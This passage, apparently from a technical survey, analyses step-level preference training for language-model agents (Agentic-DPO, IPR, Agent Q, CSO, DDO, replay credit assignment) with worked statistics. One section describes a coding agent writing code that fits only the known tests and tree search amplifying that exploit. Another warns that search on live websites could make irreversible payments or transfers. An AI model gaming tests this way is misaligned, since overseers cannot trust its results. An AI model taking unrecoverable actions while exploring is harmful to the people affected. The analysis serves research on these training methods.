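*Agentic-DPO* needs no judge because it treats the expert's action as correct. At each step of an expert run, the agent in training proposes four next actions without carrying them out. A program discards proposals that it can't parse and those that call the same tool with the same arguments as the expert's action. The rejected action is the remaining proposal to which the agent assigns the highest probability.

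If run A is the expert run, the agent's most likely alternative at the colour choice is to buy in grey. The method would then produce the pair worked out above.

On the retail customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the 9-billion-parameter agent scored 21.7% with imitation alone. Imitating the same expert runs in several formats raised the score to 23.8%, and the full method, which adds preference pairs, raised it to 41.4%. The full method also continues to imitate the expert while it trains on the pairs, so some of the last 17.6 points could come from longer training if the imitation baseline stopped earlier. An update with the full method took 1.6 times as long as an imitation update, compared with 13.6 times for the online method GRPO.

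The choice of rejected action is crucial. If the agent's samples went straight into the pairs, the average first push on the action scores would be

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(q(\cdot \mid h) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h)\right)$$

where $q$ is the expert's distribution over actions. As the paper's analysis shows, this points in the same direction as the imitation update. Such pairs would initially teach the agent nothing beyond copying the expert. Picking the most likely different action changes this by directing the whole downward push at one probable alternative.

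But an action that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose an agent must check a shirt's fabric and price, in either order. The expert checks the fabric first. The agent checks the fabric first with probability 0.45, checks the price first with probability 0.45, and buys without checking either with probability 0.10. With four samples, the rejected action is the harmless price check about 91% of the time and the blind purchase only 5% of the time. The remaining 4% produce no pair. A good alternative that the agent uses often will almost always be the rejected action in place of a rarer mistake, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

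The pairs also cover only situations that occur in expert runs, so a run like A supplies no pairs for a cart with the wrong shirt in it. The recovery variant widens the coverage a little. It inserts a call to a legitimate but unsuitable tool and an error message before an expert step, then prefixes the expert's action with a remark that the previous call failed. The correct action stays the same because the inserted call changed nothing. The agent therefore practices continuing after a failed call, but not undoing a call that had an effect.

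Removing the recovery variant lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 90.9% to 89.2%. On a version of the benchmark with changes such as renamed tools, reworded instructions and irrelevant additions, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.5%. None of those changes inserts a mistake for the agent to recover from, so the experiment shows that the variant makes the agent more robust to changes in the prompt but doesn't measure its effect on recovery.

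### A rule check on the same page

When a program can check individual actions, its verdicts can determine which actions are preferred. Verma describes this method for a web agent, starting from a log of several attempts with a pass or fail verdict on each step. For example, if the goal calls for high priority and the agent sets the priority field to low, that step fails. The code groups steps that share a web address, a fingerprint of the page's contents and a goal. Within each group, it pairs every passing action with every failing one.

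This check can expose a careless step in a successful run. Run C's purchase would fail a rule against buying from an unread listing, even though the shirt was right. But the check covers only mistakes that someone wrote a rule for, and it can't rank two actions that both pass.

Matching steps between runs is also difficult. A rotating advertisement or a clock could change a page's fingerprint, so two attempts might never appear to reach the same page. *PGPO* found that even in ALFWorld, a simple text simulation, most steps in failed runs had no match in a successful one. Looser matching would produce more pairs but could pair pages that call for different actions.

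Attempts that reach the same page can also be in different situations. The grouping key leaves out the agent's earlier steps, and the code takes the prompt from the passing attempt. Suppose two attempts reach the same listing, but one already has the right shirt in its cart. Adding a shirt is wrong in that attempt and right in the other. Unless the page or prompt shows the cart, training on the pair will penalize the action because of a difference the agent can't see.

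Pairing every passing action with every failing action on the same page also gives frequently visited pages a lot of influence. A page with ten passing and ten failing actions produces 100 pairs, while a page with one of each produces only one.

### Matching similar states across two runs

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* proposes Multi-level Preference Learning, which builds step comparisons from two complete runs without requiring identical states. The agent attempts each task four times. Each run gets the score

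$$S = R - 0.05\,\frac{U}{U_{\max}} - 0.05\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $U$ is the number of tool calls and $T$ the number of steps. The maxima come from the same four runs. The run with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the run with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

A program then goes through the chosen run and matches each state $i$ to the most similar state $j$ in the rejected run, without moving backwards. The similarity is

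$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \mathbf{1}(a_i = a_j) + \mathbf{1}(k_i = k_j) + J(\mathcal{M}_i, \mathcal{M}_j)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $k$ the tool, and $\mathcal{M}$ the agent's memory of the task so far. $J$ is the number of distinct tokens that the two memories share, divided by the number that appear in either. Training averages the DPO losses over the resulting step comparisons and adds that average to the whole-run loss.

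Up to two of the three similarity points are for doing the same thing. Matching therefore favours steps where the two runs did the same thing, although the useful comparisons are between different choices made from a similar position. The paper doesn't state a minimum similarity, so a step may be paired even if nothing in the other run resembles it. In that case, the two actions aren't alternatives to each other, and their normalizing terms don't cancel.

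The more serious problem is that the whole run's score still determines which action is preferred. If the program matches run B's polyester step with run D's opening of the cotton listing, it marks the polyester shirt as the preferred choice because run B succeeded, just as in a whole-run pair.

The score can be higher for a lucky run than for a careful one. Suppose all four attempts succeed, every step is a tool call, and the runs range from three steps (run C) to five (run A). Run C scores 0.94 and run A scores 0.90, so training would reinforce run C's blind purchase over run A.

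Matched comparisons can be useful despite these faults. Adding them to whole-run DPO raised accuracy on GAIA from 21.3% to 36.2%. But the training runs had at most three turns, so few wrong matches were possible, and the result is weak evidence about matching in a run of 60 turns.

### Groups of actions

Comparing one action at a time can undervalue steps that help only in combination. Suppose a shop has a filter menu, and an agent that opens it and ticks "cotton" succeeds 95% of the time. After opening the menu, the current agent ticks the box only 5% of the time, and when it doesn't, it succeeds 10% of the time. Opening the menu therefore has a step value of about 0.14. If scrolling through the results has a value of 0.30, it ranks above opening the menu, even though opening the menu is the first step of the best plan.

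Expert-action pairs are less exposed to this problem because each of the expert's steps is the preferred action in its own pair. A judge who sees one action at a time could still mistake using the filter menu for an unnecessary step.

Gao and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, therefore adds comparisons between groups of consecutive actions, a unit between the single action and the whole run. It first divides each expert run into these groups. For each expert group, the agent starts from the same history and produces the same number of actions. The method labels the expert's group as chosen and the agent's as rejected. It estimates success with rollouts from the end of each group, then uses the estimates to filter the pairs and sort them by difficulty.

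A language model might divide run A into three groups of steps: finding the listing, checking it, and selecting blue and buying. From the start of the final group, the agent might instead read the reviews and then buy in grey. Training would penalize both actions, although reading the reviews did no harm. If the agent took one more step before buying, the rejected group would end too early to include the mistake.

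*SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social conversation, describes the same limitation. It also uses segments of equal length to remove the normalizing term, and acknowledges that rejected segments may contain error-free turns or miss some of the errors.

Gao and colleagues tried four ways to divide the expert runs. The table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by querying a database. Each figure is a mean over three seeds.

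| Where the expert run is divided | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Into three groups of equal length | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| After every three steps | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| Where the agent is most uncertain | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| Between sub-tasks identified by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Sub-tasks worked best for both models, but they beat the next-best method by only 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. Three equal groups ranked second for the smaller model and last for the larger. Meaningful boundaries may help a little, but the ranking of the cruder methods wasn't consistent across the two models.

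The training loss has three preference terms and an imitation term, all with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{run}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{continuation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$$

Training with the group loss starts with short groups in which the expert's advantage is large, then adds longer groups and smaller advantages in two later phases. For the larger model, using all the groups from the start lowered the average score from 67.8 to 65.3.

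The whole-run and continuation terms still penalize sound steps that come before or after a mistake. The combined method scored above both whole-run and continuation training, but none of its three preference terms compares only the next action, so its gain does not show whether next-action pairs help.

### The bias and variance argument

Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that groups are better than both extremes. For runs of $T$ steps, they choose the group length

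$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\epsilon$ is the bias they are willing to accept. Their proposition then states that

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{group}} \le \min(\text{Bias}_{\text{run}}, \text{Bias}_{\text{continuation}}) + \epsilon$$

$$\text{Var}_{\text{group}} \le \frac{C \log(1/\epsilon)}{T}\,\min(\text{Var}_{\text{run}}, \text{Var}_{\text{continuation}})$$

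for some constant $C$. Groups would thus add a small bias and greatly reduce the variance.

Bias here means the error from cutting off the rewards that come after a group. Whole runs and continuations cut off no rewards, so the proof sets their bias to zero. This definition excludes the error of penalizing sound steps, which groups should reduce.

The bias result also depends on discounting rewards more than $k$ steps later so heavily that they can safely be ignored. In the experiments, the only reward came at the end of the run, and Gao and colleagues describe this setting as having $\gamma$ close to 1. The next table gives the required group length for a maximum reward of 1, their $\beta$ of 0.3 and an accepted bias of 0.1. The last column uses a tighter bound that holds when each run earns a single reward between 0 and 1.

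| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Length from the paper's formula | Length from the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 637 | 110 |

ALFWorld runs were limited to 30 turns, and runs on the other two benchmarks to 10. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, even the tighter bound requires groups several times longer than an entire run. The fixed-size groups in the experiments had three steps.

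The claim that step groups give lower variance than whole-run pairs is more plausible. A 30-step run gives one whole-run comparison or ten groups of three, and averaging ten comparisons reduces noise. The full reduction requires the groups to be independent and no more variable than whole runs. Gao and colleagues treat groups from one run as independent because they don't overlap, but they share a task and part of their history, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

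The claimed advantage over continuation pairs doesn't follow from the proof. For $N$ runs, the proof gives an upper bound on the continuation variance that shrinks like $1/(NT)$, while the group variance shrinks like $k/(NT)$. The ratio of these rates is about $k$, but the proposition requires $k/T$. An upper bound on the continuation variance also can't show that the group variance is lower, because the actual continuation variance may be far below the bound.

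The method may work better than this analysis suggests. The proof's error term comes from ignoring everything after a group, but the method estimates that part with five rollouts from the end of each group. How well it ranks two groups therefore depends mainly on how accurate those estimates are.

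## Labelling steps by rollouts and tree search

To rank two actions by outcome, a developer has to estimate how often each leads to success. The usual way is to take the action, let an agent finish the task several times, and average the final scores. With $N$ rollouts that score $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the estimated step value is

$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

In run D, the listing is open and the colour is set to grey. Buying at that point always fails, while selecting blue leads to success 95% of the time in the earlier example. Five rollouts of each action would almost certainly show which is better, but for most decisions in a long run, the actions' success rates differ by much less.

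### The noise in five rollouts

Suppose two actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and each rollout either succeeds or fails. We can calculate how often the better action gets more successes by adding its successes to the other action's failures. With five rollouts each, this total counts ten independent events, each with probability 0.6, and the better action leads whenever the total exceeds five.

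| Rollouts per action | Right order | Tie | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 13% |
| 20 | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

If the developer discards ties, about 21% of the pairs from five rollouts rank the worse action higher. Requiring a lead of at least three successes reduces this to 7%, but then only 18% of the comparisons produce a pair.

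Comparing the best and worst of many candidates makes the noise worse. If five actions all have a true value of 0.5 and each gets five rollouts, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.5 on average, just by chance.

### How the cost grows

A candidate action at step $j$ of an $n$-step run leaves $n-j$ steps for each rollout to complete. Testing $K$ candidates at every step, with $N$ rollouts each, therefore takes about

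$$KN\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

further actions. With two candidates and five rollouts, a 5-step run needs 100 of them and a 60-step run needs 17,700, as many as 295 complete runs. For the coding set-up in Zhang's survey, with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, the same procedure would use about 41 million tokens per task.

Following every branch to the end is impossible for long runs. With five choices at each step, there are 3,125 possible paths after five steps and more than $10^{41}$ after 60. Practical methods therefore limit where they branch, how many times they continue each branch, or both.

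### IPR

In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) branch only along expert runs. Their method, IPR, first trains an agent to imitate the experts. From each step of an expert run, this agent then completes the task itself. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained agent estimates the value of the expert's action and of the agent's alternative, using five rollouts for each.

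The method makes a pair if the agent's action has an estimated value below that of the expert's action by more than a threshold, and the agent's finished attempt also scored below the expert's run. The threshold was 0.5 on ALFWorld, 0.1 on InterCode-SQL and 0.01 on WebShop.

The expert's action is always the chosen one, so a noisy estimate can't teach the agent to prefer a worse action, but it can still penalize an equally good alternative. If both actions have a true value of 0.5 and rollouts simply pass or fail, the expert's estimate exceeds the agent's by a threshold of 0.5 about 5% of the time, and by a threshold of 0.01 about 38% of the time. The second condition, that the agent's attempt must also have ended worse, removes some of these false pairs.

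IPR's pairs compare everything after the branching point, as does the continuation loss that Gao and colleagues adopted from IPR. The rollouts determine whether a pair is created, but the loss can still penalize sound steps later in the rejected continuation. The full training loss also includes whole-run pairs and an imitation term.

The improved agent then looks for new pairs, for up to four rounds, but the original imitation-trained agent still does the scoring. In later rounds, the values therefore reflect how well a weaker agent than the one in training would do.

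Xiong and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 actions that rollouts had already scored. The model can score new actions without further rollouts, but agents trained on its scores did worse than agents trained on scores from rollouts.

### How tree search builds its estimates

Monte Carlo tree search gives more rollouts to actions that have done well so far, while still trying the others occasionally. Each node of the tree is a state of the task, and each branch from it is an action. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for language-model agents that repeats four operations.

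**Selection.** Starting from the root, the algorithm moves at each level to the child node $s$ with the highest value of

$$V(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(\text{parent of } s)}{N(s)}}$$

$V(s)$ is the average score of the attempts that passed through the node, $N(s)$ is the number of those attempts, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried nodes.

In the expansion step, the agent samples several possible next actions at the end of the selected path. The environment executes each action, and the resulting state becomes a new node.

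In the simulation phase, the agent continues from a new node until the task ends or it reaches a depth limit. Zhai and colleagues assign a fixed negative score to attempts that reach the limit.

**Backing up.** The final score $r$ updates every node on the path back to the root. Each node's count goes up by one, and its average becomes

$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{V(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)}$$

Suppose the search has made eight attempts from a page of shirt results, with $\eta = 1$.

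| Action | Attempts | Successes | Average | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cotton listing | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Refine the search | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| Open the polyester listing | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.02 |

The next attempt refines the search, because two attempts give little evidence about that action. If the attempt succeeds, the action's average rises to 0.67. The success also counts toward the averages of the search results page and every earlier node on the path.

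After 30 such rounds by default, Zhai and colleagues find the finished attempt with the highest score and trace it back to the root. At each level, they label the action on this path as chosen and its lowest-value *sibling* (another action from the same state) as rejected. They use the pairs to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter scorer, which then picks among actions an agent proposes. In *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) also train a scorer on sibling pairs, for teams of language models that exchange messages.

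The uneven division saves rollouts but makes some estimates very unreliable. An action with a true value of 0.6 fails on its first attempt 40% of the time. Its average is then zero, and the search may end before trying it again. Rejected actions are especially likely to have few attempts, because the search tries actions with low averages less often.

The averages also don't measure exactly how well the agent would do if it continued as usual, because they mix early continuations from a node with later ones that the search steered towards better branches. A good action can keep a low average because its first few continuations were poor.

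Stopping the search early adds to the problem. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Zhai and colleagues' search ended as soon as it found a correct answer, which left little time to test the alternatives. They give this as one reason their scorer ranked actions less accurately there than on WebShop.

### Agent Q

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) uses sibling pairs to train the agent itself, applying the DPO loss to two actions from the same node. The paper uses whole-run DPO only as a baseline, though some later summaries describe it as the Agent Q method.

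At each web page, the agent proposes several actions. The same base model, acting as a critic, ranks them by repeatedly picking the most useful one left. The ranking guides which actions the search tries first. The search then runs each attempt to the end and passes a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure back to the actions that led there.

To make pairs, Agent Q combines the two kinds of evidence:

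$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\,\tilde{Q}(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}(h,a)$$

In this formula, $\tilde{Q}$ is the average outcome from the search, $\hat{Q}$ is a value derived from the critic's ranking, and $\alpha$ sets their weights. Two actions form a pair if the search has tried both and their combined values differ by more than a threshold.

The critic can correct for a lucky result. Suppose an agent buys a shirt without reading its description, and the one attempt succeeds by luck, so that step has an average outcome of 1.0. Opening the description first has an average of 0.8. If the critic scores the two steps 0.2 and 0.9, weighting outcome and critic equally gives 0.60 for buying and 0.85 for reading, so the pair favours reading instead of buying. But a critic built from the same model as the agent may misjudge the same things, and giving it more weight increases the effect of its errors.

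Putta and colleagues justify the node-level loss with a theorem. If action $a^w$ beats $a^l$ with probability $\sigma(Q(h,a^w)-Q(h,a^l))$, the best agent under the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

As with whole-run outcome labels, the actual pairs don't follow that probability. For a gap of 0.2, the formula gives the better action a 55% chance of winning a comparison, but Agent Q always labels it the winner.

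The outcome labels can also be wrong. On OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking website, GPT-4-V judged each attempt from a final screenshot and the action history, checking the date and time, party size, user's details and whether the agent had completed the reservation. A wrong verdict would flow back to every action on the path.

### TGPO

*TGPO* (tree-guided preference optimization, 2025) also trains web agents on branches from a shared state, preferring the action with the higher total reward at each node. It contrasts this with KTO, which can give conflicting labels to a step that occurs in both desirable and undesirable runs.

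It then weights the DPO loss on each pair by

$$\frac{|r_w-r_l|}{\sigma(R_s)}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two rewards. The purpose is to give important decisions more influence, on the grounds that the rewards differ more where a choice matters more.

The denominator may undo this. If $\sigma(R_s)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards at that node, every node with two branches gets the same weight, because the standard deviation is proportional to the gap. Rewards of 0.95 and 0 would count no more than rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. The weight would still distinguish large from small gaps within a node, but it would not show which nodes are critical. Dividing by a spread calculated over all nodes would avoid this.

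### Critical Step Optimization

In Critical Step Optimization (CSO), Li and colleagues start with the agent's failed runs and look for points where a different action leads to success. This avoids estimating a value for every step.

1. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
2. A process reward model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Here this is Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, with a written rubric.
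3. The step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. For each high-scoring alternative, the agent in training takes over and continues to the end.
5. If the final answer is correct, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the original becomes the rejected one.

In run D, the expert might propose selecting blue instead of buying. The purchase would score low on the rubric and the colour selection high. If the agent then buys the right shirt, the two actions form a preference pair.

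The rubric gives 35% of its weight to correct code, 25% to relevance, 20% to logical progress, 15% to the use of available information and 5% to the quality of the reasoning. It also penalizes copying an answer from a published benchmark dataset without checking it. The scores provide evidence about the process that a correct final answer would not.

CSO keeps an alternative action only if the agent in training can continue from it and succeed. Without this check, CSO might keep an expert's action that only an expert could follow up.

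The filter alone produced 4,126 pairs, but only 671 remained when Li and colleagues added an outcome check, which required a successful continuation. Training on the 671 pairs gave 49.5% accuracy on the 103 text-only GAIA questions, compared with 43.6% for the 4,126 pairs, a difference of about six questions. The outcome check without the filter produced 1,967 pairs and 48.5% accuracy. The filter therefore mainly saved rollouts, while the outcome check seems to have improved the pairs.

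Li and colleagues call each surviving step verified, but a success after the alternative action doesn't prove that the alternative caused it. The agent's later choices are partly random, so it might also have succeeded after repeating the original action.

This could matter, because only about 16% of the filtered pairs survived the check. If each pair had one continuation, and repeating the original action would have led to success 8% of the time, half of the apparent flips would have happened without changing the action. At the same 8% rate, if five alternatives no better than the original were tried at each step, at least one would succeed at about 34% of steps.

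A simple control would be to continue from the original action as many times as from the alternatives, but CSO does not do this. The evidence against the original action is a single failed run, which Li and colleagues selected because it failed.

The method can also label the wrong step as critical while still producing a useful pair. Suppose a failed run adds the polyester shirt, removes it and later buys the cotton shirt in grey. An expert proposes opening the cotton listing instead of adding the polyester shirt, and the agent continues from there and selects blue. The run now succeeds because the agent got a second chance to choose the colour, but the pair still correctly discourages adding the polyester shirt, a step correctly judged to be bad under the rubric.

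### Keeping several successful branches

When two actions from the same state both succeed, ordinary preference training must either rank one above the other or leave both out. For example, an agent may check a shirt's fabric first or its price first, and there is no reason to suppress either order. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, train the agent to keep both.

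DDO starts from a successful run and selects up to five points spread along it. At each point, it restores the state and asks an expert model for up to three different actions. The expert then continues from each action to the end of the run. This produces a set of branches from each restored state, with every branch marked as a success or a failure.

For the successful branches, DDO sets a target distribution. If $q_{\text{ref}}(j)$ is the share of branch $j$ under the reference model, the target share is

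$$q(j) = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{i} q_{\text{ref}}(i)^{\alpha}}$$

The agent should keep the reference model's relative preferences when $\alpha = 1$ and treat all successful branches equally when $\alpha = 0$. Ko and colleagues use 0.5, which turns shares of 80% and 20% into 67% and 33%.

The loss then compares two branches $u$ and $v$ at a time. If both succeeded, the target label for $u$ over $v$ depends only on how common each is under the reference model:

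$$p^* = \sigma\!\left(\beta\,(1-\alpha)\,\log\frac{q_{\text{ref}}(v)}{q_{\text{ref}}(u)}\right)$$

In the example, raising the rarer branch from 20% to 33% doubles its odds, which gives it a target label of 0.517 when $\beta = 0.1$. Training stops raising the odds once they have doubled, whereas a label of 1 would keep raising them indefinitely. A success paired with a failure still gets a label of 1, so the loss for that pair is the ordinary DPO loss.

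Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, WebShop and BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules by moving words. In the table, DPO and DDO learned from the same branches. The last column is the number of distinct successful routes divided by the number of attempts, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success | WebShop success | Distinct successful routes per attempt |
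|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82% | 90% | 26% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 84% | 94% | 26% | 0.31 |
| DDO | 92% | 99% | 36% | 0.40 |

DPO slightly improved success but narrowed the range of successful routes, while DDO improved both. The WebShop result is less certain because DDO succeeded in 18 of 50 shopping sessions against DPO's 13, and the route count comes from only three sessions with 20 attempts each.

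Ko and colleagues' results depended on how they collected the branches as well as on the loss. They also tried sampling complete runs separately and comparing a success with a failure at the first point where they diverged. About 79% of those comparisons fell in the first fifth of the run, whereas with deliberate branching 56% fell at or after the midpoint. Compared with separate sampling, deliberate branching raised DPO's success rate from 76% to 84% on BabyAI and from 78% to 94% on BabaIsAI. It raised DDO's from 87% to 92% on BabyAI and from 83% to 99% on BabaIsAI.

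Reusing the start of a run also saves work. On the same two benchmarks, branching took 28.6 requests to the expert and about 60,000 tokens for each distinct successful run it found, compared with 65.3 requests and 156,000 tokens for sampling complete runs.

The failed branches and the comparisons appear to be essential. Before further training, the model's average success on BabyAI and BabaIsAI was 86%. DDO raised it to 96%, but when Ko and colleagues trained the agent only to imitate the successful branches, for the same number of updates, average success fell to 64%.

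They also tested whether a wider range of routes helps an agent recover. On BabyAI, they replaced one action in a successful run with a different valid action and let the agent continue. DDO's agent succeeded 75.2% of the time and DPO's 69.7%. Each method had at most 120 runs, so the difference is at most six or seven runs. The replacement actions were not necessarily mistakes, so the test measures recovery from disruption more than correction of an agent's own errors.

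### Lucky results at the end of a branch

Every method so far relies at least partly on the outcomes of complete attempts. If an attempt succeeds for a bad reason, the actions that led to the success still get credit for it. More rollouts of run C's unread purchase, for example, only confirm its high value.

Pairs from other tasks can correct a lucky guess. A weak check is more serious, because a search can find its weakness more reliably than ordinary sampling does. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's attempts produce code that fits only the known tests, and that this code always passes. In 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one produces such code is about 45%.

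After the first such success, the selection rule gives that branch a higher score and tends to return to it. Zhai and colleagues' rule for making pairs starts from the highest-scoring attempt, so the trick could then supply the chosen action at every level of the path, turning a rare exploit into a series of step-level preferences for it.

CSO is less exposed in one respect because it never treats the agent's original successes as good examples. But an alternative action can still pass CSO's check because of a lucky continuation or a weak test. The process filter can block a bad alternative, but it judges only the action at the branching point, not the steps the agent takes afterwards.

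### Who finishes the run

A step value always belongs to a particular agent. The four methods with a known division of labour make different choices.

| Method | Where branches start | Who proposes the alternative | Who finishes the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | Every step of an expert run | The agent | The imitation-trained agent |
| Agent Q | States reached by the search | The agent | The agent |
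| CSO | Low-scoring steps in the agent's failed runs | A stronger model | The agent |
| DDO | Up to five points in a successful run | A stronger model | The stronger model |

A mistake looks nearly harmless in rollout outcomes, as it does in whole-run labels, if the agent that finishes the run usually repairs it. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time after opening the cotton listing. If it adds the polyester shirt instead, it notices and removes the shirt 95% of the time, then succeeds in 80% of those runs. The two step values are therefore 0.80 and 0.76. Each action would need about 860 rollouts for the difference to be twice its standard error.

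A stronger agent makes this problem worse because it repairs more mistakes. In DDO, the expert could add the polyester shirt as an alternative action, then remove it and complete the purchase, so both branches would count as successes. If the reference model opened the cotton listing 80% of the time and added the polyester shirt 20% of the time, DDO's loss, which is meant to promote diversity, would train the agent towards 67% and 33%, making the mistake more common.

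A weaker agent causes the opposite error. It rarely follows up a good first move, such as opening the filter menu in the earlier example, so its rollouts give that move a low value. An expert's rollouts would show that the move can lead to success, although the weaker agent might still be unable to use it. In both cases, the estimated value depends on the skill of the agent that finishes the run as well as on the move.

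### Returning to the same state

Rollouts also require a way to return to the point where the branches split. In a text simulation, the program can replay the earlier actions or load a saved state. For a command-line task, it can save a copy of the machine and restore it later. None of these methods can undo a payment, a sent email or a reservation on a live website.

Putta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't always undo its actions on real websites. They also warn that unsupervised search could be risky in tasks where mistakes have consequences, such as bank transfers. Zhai and colleagues use search only to collect training data, so their finished agent doesn't have to undo anything. The developer still needs a way to undo actions while making the pairs.

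Even if the agent only browses, it may not be able to return to the same state. A restaurant table for seven o'clock may be free during the first branch and gone during the second. If the second branch fails for this reason, the rollout labels will attribute the failure to its action instead of the change in availability. Alternating rollouts between the branches would spread such changes more evenly, although it would add noise to both.

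In CSO, the original run always comes before the alternatives. If a search service was down during the original run but working again during the check, almost any alternative could appear to rescue the task. Repeating the original action at the same time as the alternatives would expose both this problem and ordinary luck.

Ko and colleagues limit their experiments to environments where they can restore the state. They suggest that learned simulators, or existing logs of agents in similar situations, could extend the method to other settings. Both would avoid repeating irreversible actions, but an inaccurate simulator could give an action the wrong value every time, and branches from different logs might differ in more than the action being compared.

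## Whether step scores find the steps that mattered

Rollouts, tree search and model judges all score steps, and a developer can use the scores to decide where to make a pair and which action to prefer. As with iStar, better results after training don't prove that the scores identified the right steps.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, used online reinforcement learning to update a customer-service agent once from a fixed batch of runs, and varied how they divided each run's credit among its turns. Concentrating the credit on turns that made measurable progress gave an average test score of 0.510, compared with 0.484 for training on success or failure alone. Moving the same credit to random turns gave 0.513, so the improvement does not seem to come from picking out the turns that made progress. Spreading the credit evenly gave the highest score, 0.563.

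### Changing one step and replaying the rest

A more direct test is to restore the run to the moment before a step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue to the end many times. The researcher also does this with the original action, because a run that failed once with that action might succeed on another try. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of changing the action.

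*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a variant in which the agent draws a new action itself. Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. If run D restarts from its search, the agent gets another chance to select blue, so the search appears to have caused the failure. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a redraw still has a statistically detectable effect, which in run D is the purchase in grey.

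Shah tested the method on artificial runs with known causes. In a three-step run where the middle step decided the outcome, the rule identified that step. Runs with two causes are harder. For example, an agent might open a listing preset to grey and then fail to choose a colour. Correcting either step would fix the purchase, so each looks fully responsible when considered separately.

The *Shapley value* divides the blame by averaging a step's effect over both situations, with the other step redrawn and with it kept. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure when the steps in $S$ stay as they were and the agent redraws the others. The first step's share is

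$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

In Shah's example, each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the exact share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The method can evidently recover a clear cause. Real runs are harder because many steps may have small effects.

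### Two replays of the same steps

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, checked whether replay gives the same answer twice. (This is Haiyue Zhang, not the author of the survey of credit assignment.) The study used 43 ALFWorld runs by a 7-billion-parameter agent and four steps from each run, or 172 steps. At each step, the agent continued 16 times from the original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, for a total of

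$$43 \times 4 \times 5 \times 16 \times 2 = 27{,}520 \text{ continuations}$$

A step's measured effect was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives.

The two sets of effects had a *Pearson correlation* of 0.736. This measures how closely they follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship. The *Spearman correlation*, which compares only how the two sets rank the steps, was 0.330, with a 95% interval from 0.134 to 0.517.

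An invented example shows how the two can differ so much.

| Step | Effect in first replay | Effect in second replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The Pearson correlation here is 0.99 because the one large effect appears in both replays. The Spearman correlation is zero because the other four steps are ranked in reverse order. Zhang's data probably also have a few large effects and many near zero. Even with 16 continuations per action, only 3 of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero.

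More replays improved the measured sizes much faster than their order. The table compares the first replay, at different numbers of continuations, with the full second replay.

| Continuations per action | Pearson | Spearman | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
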